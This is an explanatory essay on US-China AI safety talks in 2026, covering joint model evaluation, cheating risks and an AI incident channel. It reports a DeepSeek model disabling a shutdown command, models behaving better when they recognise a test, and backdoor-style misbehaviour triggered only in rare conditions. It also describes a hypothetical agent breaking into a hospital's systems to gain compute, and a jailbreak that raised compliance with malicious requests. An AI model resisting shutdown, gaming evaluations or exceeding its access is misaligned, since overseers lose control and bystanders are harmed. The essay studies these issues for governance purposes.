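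Just before Trump visited Beijing in May, several Chinese institutions described AI as a shared danger. The official People's Daily listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge for both countries. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos to explain why AI risk had become a global issue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that both countries could become less secure the harder each pursued technological advantage. She favoured exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but said China wouldn't accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

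Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to set up official talks on AI. Much of the evidence that Mythos was responsible comes from the timing. Washington had shown little interest in discussing AI safety with China since Trump returned to office. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* dates the change to April 24, when a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda. Anthropic had announced Mythos 17 days earlier. White House officials also acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a communication channel with China essential. The subject of the talks is also consistent with Mythos having prompted them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. After the summit, he said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

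Chinese experts wanted talks before Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the US and Chinese governments to resume their dialogue on AI. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Trump had been planning to visit China since the previous autumn, and unofficial meetings between experts had continued. China had also suggested that Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister lead the talks. Mythos probably had less effect on China's interest in talks than on Washington's willingness to respond.

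Washington had competitive motives for the talks as well as a fear of shared disaster. If the United States began reviewing its most capable models before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones could catch up, unless China introduced similar reviews. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who wanted talks partly so that Americans could understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Some Chinese experts fear much the same thing, that joint testing of models would become a way to collect intelligence. About two weeks before the summit, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was a country other than the United States setting the global standard.

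Beijing also kept responding competitively after agreeing to AI talks with Washington, rather than settling on the shared-hazard framing. The Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reported that in August a social media account that often signals official thinking wrote that the talks had to separate real security threats from "mere technological competition", and that both sides had to draw the line together. The Business Times reported that Chinese officials were meanwhile preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. In September, the minister of state security publicly warned about Mythos.

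### Does cooperation need an accident?

Geopolitechs argues that shocks, not years of debate, have driven many major turning points in governing new technology. The dates partly support this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. But comparable measures took years after the first Soviet atomic test and Sputnik.

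An accident can lead to cooperation only if it becomes public. Five days before Sputnik, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government kept it secret for three decades, and no agreement on reporting accidents followed. If an AI company or government hid a serious failure, countries could similarly lose their best opportunity to cooperate.

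A breakthrough alone has sometimes been enough to make rivals cooperate. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined five other countries within about a year in secret talks on restricting nuclear exports. The superpowers may have cooperated in this case because India was a third party, and its test threatened their shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states without putting either of them ahead of the other. Similar reasoning could explain why Bessent chose non-state actors as the subject of the AI talks. Both governments would be harmed if criminals had something like Mythos, whichever of them was ahead.

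Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the two governments agreed on an incident channel only after the break-in. Mythos may have prompted the talks, and the break-in may have given them a specific problem to address, though neither government has explained its decisions this way.

American behaviour in these cases also depended on whether the United States was ahead. It proposed cooperation in 1946, and agreed to it in 2026, while it had a lead it expected to shrink. In 1949, 1957 and 2025, when a rival had just caught up or passed it in some respect, it accelerated its own programmes. Eisenhower's letter to Bulganin is a partial exception. Some Chinese observers instead think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. The 1946 offer doesn't fit that view well, since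 the United States then had a nuclear monopoly, although Baruch's terms would have protected that monopoly for some time.

Five cases are too few to establish either pattern, and they aren't independent. Three come from the same Cold War rivalry, and Truman's response in 1949 followed directly from the failure of 1946. The cases are also famous partly because the reactions were large. In 2021 the top American general compared a Chinese hypersonic missile test to Sputnik, but nothing like the response of 1958 followed. The effects of a breakthrough are also hard to separate from those of other events. Much of the American military build-up after 1949, for example, came only once the Korean War had started.

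Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as close to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than relying on how things ended. The cases can then show what is possible, but not how often it will happen. Truman's conduct shows that a leader can call for joint control and still accelerate, and the Mythos talks show that two rivals can agree within weeks to discuss a new danger.

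There are also good reasons to expect AI to go differently. Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb and Sputnik. AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to the atomic bombings, which everyone knew about when Baruch spoke. The United States also hasn't yet had to react to a Chinese model that is clearly as dangerous as Mythos. If Z.ai's cofounder is right about how soon China will have one, Washington will be in the same position as after the Soviet test, except that it is already talking to its rival.

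## What could joint evaluation of AI models consist of?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He didn't say what the exchange would include. The two governments could share a few written procedures, or they could let each other's specialists test unreleased models. Written procedures would be easy to share but would prove little. Access to unreleased models would teach each government much more about the danger, but it would also reveal which country is ahead.

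An evaluation of a frontier model is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do when people try hard to get it to perform. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known software flaw and tests whether it can build a complete working attack. Others measure propensity, or what a model does without being asked. In one such test, the Chinese company Fangcun AI warned a small DeepSeek model of a coming shutdown without telling it clearly how to respond. In some runs the model disabled the shutdown command and kept working, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026).

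Evaluators also test safeguards, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, tests both knowledge and safeguards. The American company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, the US government agency that tests AI models. The answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

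A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it depends on how hard the testers tried. If a model can write a working attack in one attempt out of ten, testers who allow one attempt per task will record a success rate of 10%. If they allow ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A criminal willing to make ten attempts would get the higher rate. Testers also use elicitation techniques, such as telling the model to think step by step, to draw out its best performance. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, points out.

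A rival can use the same score to judge both hazard and strength. If an American model did very well on ExploitBench, a Chinese official would learn that both criminals and American intelligence agencies could do serious damage with it.

### Exchanging test methods

The most modest form of joint evaluation is an exchange of questions, scoring rules and advice on running tests. Each government learns which dangers the other side tests for, but not how dangerous the other's models are. The exchange could also help a careless laboratory find a problem it had never looked for. If a Chinese company learned to test whether its models help people make biological weapons, Americans would be safer too.

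Even this reveals some sensitive information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that developers can use elicitation techniques to make their models more capable. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone seeking that ability measure their progress. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks may contain expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

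A government could cheat by sending old tests and keeping its best ones. It could also pass the questions it receives to its developers, who could train their models to do well on them without making the models safer. Max Fenkell of Scale AI says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why his company kept DualChem's questions away from the models. Washington and Beijing would therefore do better to exchange instructions for writing a test, with a few examples, and each write their own questions.

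### Running the same tests separately

The two countries could also agree on a test, run it on their own models and compare the results. This would show whether a fault is limited to one company or common to many. If American and Chinese models both disabled shutdown commands, for instance, researchers would have reason to suspect the training methods the models share.

Comparing scores also reveals who is ahead, which can make a close race more dangerous. The governments could hide most of this information by reporting only whether a model had exceeded an agreed danger level, though they would still learn whose model exceeded it first.

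A government could easily cheat without falsifying anything. It could test a weak version of a model, or allow one attempt per task where its rival allowed ten, and report a success rate of 10% instead of 65%. It could also lie about the result. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods of proving that a reported result came from a particular model, and Bucknall and colleagues list such verifiable audits among the subjects that rivals could study together.

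Even honest results need careful interpretation. If DualChem's 600 questions are independent of one another, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a Chinese model at 67% and an American one at 70% might be equally good.

### Testing each other's released models

Governments can test a rival's model without an agreement once it is on the market. This is easier for the United States, whose testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on their own computers and see what it does with its safeguards removed. Chinese testers have to reach most American models through the companies' own services, where they can't always tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Some companies won't serve them at all. China therefore has more to gain than the United States from an agreement on access.

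Tests of released models reveal little new about capability because customers can already see most of it. The testers may give away more, since a detailed report shows which methods they use and which weaknesses they know how to find. Developers who run the model on their own computers could cheat by recognising the testers' accounts and giving them a safer version. They can't do this if testers download the weights, but they could train the model to misbehave only in rare circumstances that testers are unlikely to try. Testers can also cheat, by comparing a rival's old model with their own country's newest one or by publishing only the embarrassing results.

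The main drawback is that a warning about an open-weight model comes too late for anyone to withdraw the model. The tests can also cause trouble. In October 2026 a security team reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

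### Admitting foreign testers to unreleased models

Testing a model before release gives its developer a chance to fix it or hold it back. If Chinese specialists could test the next Mythos before launch, or Americans could test Z.ai's competing model, they might find dangers that the developer had missed. They would also learn how capable the rival's next model was, roughly when it would be released, and something about the building's security.

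Bucknall and colleagues worry that visiting testers could misuse their access or tamper with the systems they use, although such interference would probably not go completely undetected, in the researchers' view. Some engineers have built early versions of a sealed computing environment in which the host can't read the test questions. A well-designed one might also keep the tester from copying the model. The host could still cheat by presenting a weaker model than the one it planned to release. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters, would expose a later switch if inspectors could check the released version, but it wouldn't reveal a model the host had never mentioned.

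Rivals have allowed this sort of access before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first. An AI agreement could similarly specify in advance which tests visitors run and which results they take home. But those measurements and flights concerned things both sides already knew existed, whereas an AI company may not want a rival to know that a model exists.

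### How risky is each kind of cooperation?

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, look beyond evaluation to safety research in general. They judge each area by whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world
- help the rival more than oneself
- expose other sensitive information, such as details of a country's infrastructure
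- give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm

They apply these criteria to four areas, including verification, protocols and infrastructure. Verification means methods of checking claims, such as claims about how much computing power a data centre used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Allows deliberate harm |
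|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification suit cooperation between rivals better than evaluations and infrastructure do, but they don't advise against working on the latter two. The ratings in the table are informed judgements rather than measurements, and none exceeds "moderate".

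The paper deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols rate as low-risk partly because they contain what everyone already knows, so a government that chose projects only by their low risk could end up with many documents that are safe to share but do little good. Bessent's "best practices" could be either protocols or evaluations, depending on whether the two sides exchange general procedures or the tests themselves.

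Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid leaks by working on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. But Washington and Beijing are more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and testing for those requires more secret knowledge. Loss of control may be the best subject for a first joint test. Checking whether a model disables a shutdown command, as Fangcun did, requires no knowledge of pathogens or military networks, and neither country benefits if the other's models fail. There is still some risk, because a system that obeys its operators is also more useful to an army.

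### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Saad Siddiqui, a joint first author of that paper, also led *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of where the two countries' views overlap. The team read 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included laws, standards and company papers but excluded international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

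The researchers read every document line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or policy it discussed, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of them then separately rated the overlap between the countries' positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any disagreements until they agreed. They didn't measure how often their initial ratings matched, so readers can't tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

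Chinese and American positions overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. They overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both countries wanted standardised tests before and after release, but they tested for different things. CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated institute, included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. It tested whether a model would produce forbidden text. American officials cared more about whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would.

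Both sides could therefore learn from exchanging test methods. A model might refuse every question on a Chinese list of forbidden questions but still give the same help to a user who patiently asks a series of innocent-looking ones. American testers could learn from China's experience of checking models against detailed rules, although many of those rules concern political content.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to test for capabilities relevant to national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They wanted separate talks on technical standards to be limited to ordinary product safety. They collected their documents in April 2024, and many of the American quotations came from Biden's now-revoked order on AI. But the recommendation is still relevant, since Bessent has named both subjects for the new talks. Chinese officials also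 seem to share more of the American concerns than they did, judging by their regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks.

### Joint tests among allies

Governments have already evaluated AI models jointly, but mostly with friendly countries. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 for an international network of such institutes, using testing software from Britain and Singapore. Any of them could have downloaded the model alone, but the joint exercise let them learn whether different teams could get comparable results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

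In December 2024, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. This is the clearest precedent for giving foreign testers access to an unreleased model. But Britain is a close ally that already shares intelligence with the United States, so the test is little evidence of whether OpenAI would give Chinese officials the same access.

China doesn't belong to the network, but in February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched their own, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes its members, which include CAICT, as closer to the state than their Western counterparts. Those ties would help them bring foreign test methods into Chinese regulation, but they make it harder for foreigners to know whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent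 opinion. The essay adds that the Carnegie Endowment calls the Chinese network a loose coalition, so it may be unable to commit its members to anything.

The Western institutes have changed their names and, to some extent, their purpose. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science". China Focus interprets such changes as a move from shared vulnerability to competitive advantage. That may be too gloomy about the network, because technicians who agree on measurement would be useful whichever motive prevails, and China might find such a group easier to work with.

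Researchers have kept up more contact than officials. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have met since 2019 and maintain a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. The glossary matters because two governments can't compare their evaluations of "autonomous capability" unless they mean the same thing by it.

### Do one-sided tests inform or compete?

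CAISI has tested Chinese models without Chinese partners. For its most recent published assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 23, 2026), it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, so two allies jointly evaluated a rival's model. They used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with other models.

A test can both inform users and serve competition, as CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models did in September 2025. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. The American models CAISI chose for comparison complied with 8%. DeepSeek users in any country would want to know that. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue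 that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and that American AI dominated. His remarks would have given a Chinese company little reason to send CAISI its next model.

Others want to make such tests routine. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, lists jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents among the flaws for officials to look for. Seventy-two hours is long enough to run automated tests, but not to study carefully whether a model helps novices make a weapon. A fast warning would help businesses decide whether to install the model. But the Chinese editors introduced the proposal as "confrontational" thinking really meant to justify suppressing China.

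They have a point about the purpose, since the report also calls for allies to act together to limit the spread of Chinese AI, but that doesn't make the test results wrong. Readers can judge a one-sided evaluation by whether the testers ran the same tests on their own country's models, published enough detail for others to repeat them and warned the developer before announcing a dangerous flaw. If a model's weights are open, a Chinese laboratory that doubts an American result can run the test itself.

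Bad results also have more influence than good ones. Qian found that people in Washington discount the lower scores of Chinese models by asking whether the tests miss something. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee warned in a joint report on Chinese models of differences in behaviour that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning is technically reasonable, since testers can't try every situation. But if officials believe every alarming result and distrust every reassuring one, testing will only add to their fear.

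Chinese evaluations of Chinese models might be more persuasive. Fangcun, a company from Tsinghua, described faults in the new DeepSeek model but also reported that it was clearly safer than its predecessors. The company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. Li complained that DeepSeek was putting much more effort into safety without announcing it. But China has few independent testers like Fangcun, and Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese laboratories are scared to disclose anything that might hurt their reputation abroad. American officials make that fear more reasonable when they use every disclosed flaw as a sales argument.

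### The pledge to exchange testing practices

Bessent's statement on November 10 was an expectation, not an agreement. He listed exchanging testing practices and keeping human judgement in command of AI among the aims of the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found little prospect of anything more ambitious. Chan said Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely.

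Before he met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A voluntary exchange of evaluation methods would be compatible with that position, but a rule barring both countries from releasing a model until it passes an agreed test probably would not.

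The day after the meeting, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports on his interview, doesn't mention model testing, so it is unclear whether the two sides exchanged anything or set a date to do so. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He apparently sees no conflict between keeping that lead and sharing ways to make those models safer.

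CAISI would be the obvious American agency to carry out an exchange, but it may be ill-equipped for it. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which rewrites another outlet's reporting, says the agency has no permanent director and has stopped publishing safety assessments. Its budget is reportedly $10 million a year. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, told AFP that she expects more progress from researchers comparing evaluations than from governments negotiating binding standards. Trump and Xi could still give those researchers official backing when they meet again in Miami in mid-December.

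## Can an incident channel work between AI rivals?

Some dangerous models will pass any test, so Washington and Beijing also need a way to warn each other once an AI system has escaped or broken into something. They agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on November 16 that the channel was not yet operating, and neither government had published any rules for it. The rules matter more than the equipment, because American and Chinese leaders can already telephone each other, but Chinese officials didn't take the call in several past crises.

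### What the two governments have to settle

The agreement doesn't define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor whose comments The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

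The choice between these triggers has large practical effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents from one country get into computers in the other 1,000 times a year, and that five of these cases threaten something as important as a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, the other government would receive almost three messages a day, nearly all of them trivial. If engineers screened the cases first, caught 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passed on 2% of the rest, the other government would get about 24 messages a year, fewer than one in five of them serious. A duty officer could manage that number, but about one serious case every two years would go unreported.

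The governments could use both triggers if they treated the messages differently. Minor intrusions could go into a monthly list, while anything that endangered lives would require an immediate warning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government will report an attack it ordered, so in practice the second category means attacks by criminals and terrorists. The government sending the warning may know little more about these attacks than the government receiving it.

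An incident channel also needs someone on each side to respond. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks the two countries can set these up without trusting each other, as long as both admit that they are vulnerable. Triolo wants technical staff to run the channel, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. So far, senior officials have mostly dealt with each other directly.

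A government also can't warn anyone about an accident that a company hasn't reported to it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries must first require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Some rules already exist. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The ordinary reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the federal government. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. That rule would help the Chinese government learn quickly that a Chinese hospital had been hit, but it is less clear that it would make a Chinese laboratory report an agent that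 had broken into a hospital abroad.

### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a hospital in Chengdu loses access to its patient records and has to turn ambulances away. An American company was testing an agent in California, where it is 10 a.m. The agent searched for more computing power, got into a Chinese software supplier's systems and locked the hospital's files while changing access permissions.

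The hospital's engineers assume that criminals want a ransom, and they report the attack within an hour. By 6 a.m., national investigators have traced it to rented servers in the United States. It could be the work of a criminal gang, an American intelligence agency or a runaway AI agent. If the channel accepts questions as well as warnings, Beijing can use it before deciding who or what is responsible. It can send the time of the attack and the server addresses, and ask whether Washington knows the cause. An American duty officer acknowledges the message within minutes and promises an update in two hours, even if there is nothing new to report.

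In California, the company noticed at 11 a.m. that the agent was contacting unfamiliar machines and stopped it. Nobody there has heard about the hospital. If the law requires the company to call a federal office within an hour, that office will already have the company's report when the Chinese question arrives, and can quickly match the addresses. If the company's lawyers spend a week deciding whether the event is reportable, the American duty officer has nothing to send. Even a willing company may need days to recognise its own agents' work, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

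In a useful reply, Washington would tell Beijing that a company's agent probably caused the damage, that no government agency directed it, and when the company stopped it. Washington would also explain how to unlock the files and recognise any copies of the agent still running, but would not need to explain how the model works. Beijing would then report whether the instructions had worked, ask for the agent's logs, and ideally promise not to retaliate while its investigators checked the logs.

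Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An intelligence agency that had attacked the hospital would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese investigators start by putting the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. If a guilty government would be just as likely as an innocent one to send an apology, receiving one shouldn't change their estimate. But suppose the message contains the agent's logs and a way to unlock the files, which an innocent government would send 90% of the time and a guilty one only 10%. The chance of a deliberate attack falls to:

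(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

If no such message comes, it rises to:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

The more reliable the channel seems, the more likely each government is to take the other's silence as a sign of guilt. This would be dangerous if Washington were silent only because a company hadn't told it anything. The two governments should therefore get their companies reporting quickly before they rely on the channel, or at least agree that "we don't know yet" is an acceptable early answer.

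### The lines to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It opened that August, and operators tested it every hour. The line used teletype rather than telephone so that each leader could write in his own language and the other side could translate carefully.

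The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to help. Soviet ships nearby could see them take off, so Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. An AI channel would be used in much the same way, to explain something the other side can already see and might misread.

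In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Each side would give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The word "unexplained" is worth copying in an AI agreement, because it requires a government to send a warning before it knows whose fault the incident is. Neither country is known to have reported a weapon accident under the agreement, so nobody can say how well the promise to report them would have held.

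The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, gave the United States and the Soviet Union permanent offices for exchanging notices. Staff worked around the clock and sent thousands of routine messages in fixed formats, mostly about missile launches and arms control inspections. Even when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep announcing its launches of long-range missiles.

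In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well, which makes the centers the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any interference, so a working channel does not ensure that the two governments will agree on the facts.

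A warning can also reach the wrong office. Norway told Russia before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the news didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they realised the rocket was heading away from Russia. An American warning about the Chengdu hospital could fail the same way if it reached an economic ministry and stayed there while the security services planned a response.

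### What the Chernobyl treaty leaves out

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. The treaty that followed, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, requires a government to notify other countries when a release of radiation may cross a border and affect safety there. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The government must then add details such as the likely cause, how the release may develop and what the government has done to protect people. A notice about an AI incident could cover almost all the same items.

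The treaty makes reporting optional for accidents involving nuclear weapons. It also relies on governments to admit what happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists later traced it to the area around the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, where the Soviet government had hidden the 1957 explosion. Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

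Other countries at least knew that someone had released ruthenium, but an AI accident may be harder to detect. If someone copies a dangerous model from a laboratory, or an agent escapes and its developers stop it before it does any damage, the other government may never find out. A channel would probably work best for incidents that the victim would notice anyway, and worst for near misses, even though those could teach both countries the most.

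### When Beijing didn't answer

The American record with China is worse. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. Two years later, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and American officials spent hours trying to get anyone senior in Beijing to talk to them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later blamed Washington for not creating the right atmosphere.

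The telephones worked, but in a system where senior officials wait for the leadership to agree on a position, a minister who answers too early takes a personal risk. Refusing a call is also a way of showing anger. Chinese strategists have sometimes argued that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. This argument has some merit, but it applies poorly to AI accidents, since neither country wants the other's AI agents running out of control in its hospitals.

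The Belgrade bombing is the most worrying precedent for the Chengdu case. The United States had harmed Chinese citizens and explained that it was a mistake, caused by planners using an outdated map, but many Chinese people never believed this. A duty officer who can acknowledge a technical message without a political decision would avoid part of this problem. Logs that Chinese engineers could check for themselves would be more convincing than an explanation they couldn't verify.

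### The talks from Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a promise that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares with the later one on military AI. Formal talks then stopped until 2026.

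At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue but, according to Lim and Kok, didn't formalise it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results mentions 200 Boeing aircraft and restored access for American beef, but not AI.

The details began to appear on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic talks, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Only twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, and China had denied it. According to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent also told CNBC that he wanted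 protocols for runaway agents and for non-state actors.

Trump and Xi confirmed both agreements in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
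| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording, and Chinese statements still refer to AI. The difference in wording is harmless if both governments mean the same thing, but a channel for superintelligence incidents, read literally,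 would exclude every AI accident so far. Neither side's text defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline for a reply.

### From New York to Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Officials had left the details to be settled in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19.

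Neither leader is known to have settled those details there. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports Xi's call for human control of AI but doesn't mention the channel. The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when anyone would negotiate them.

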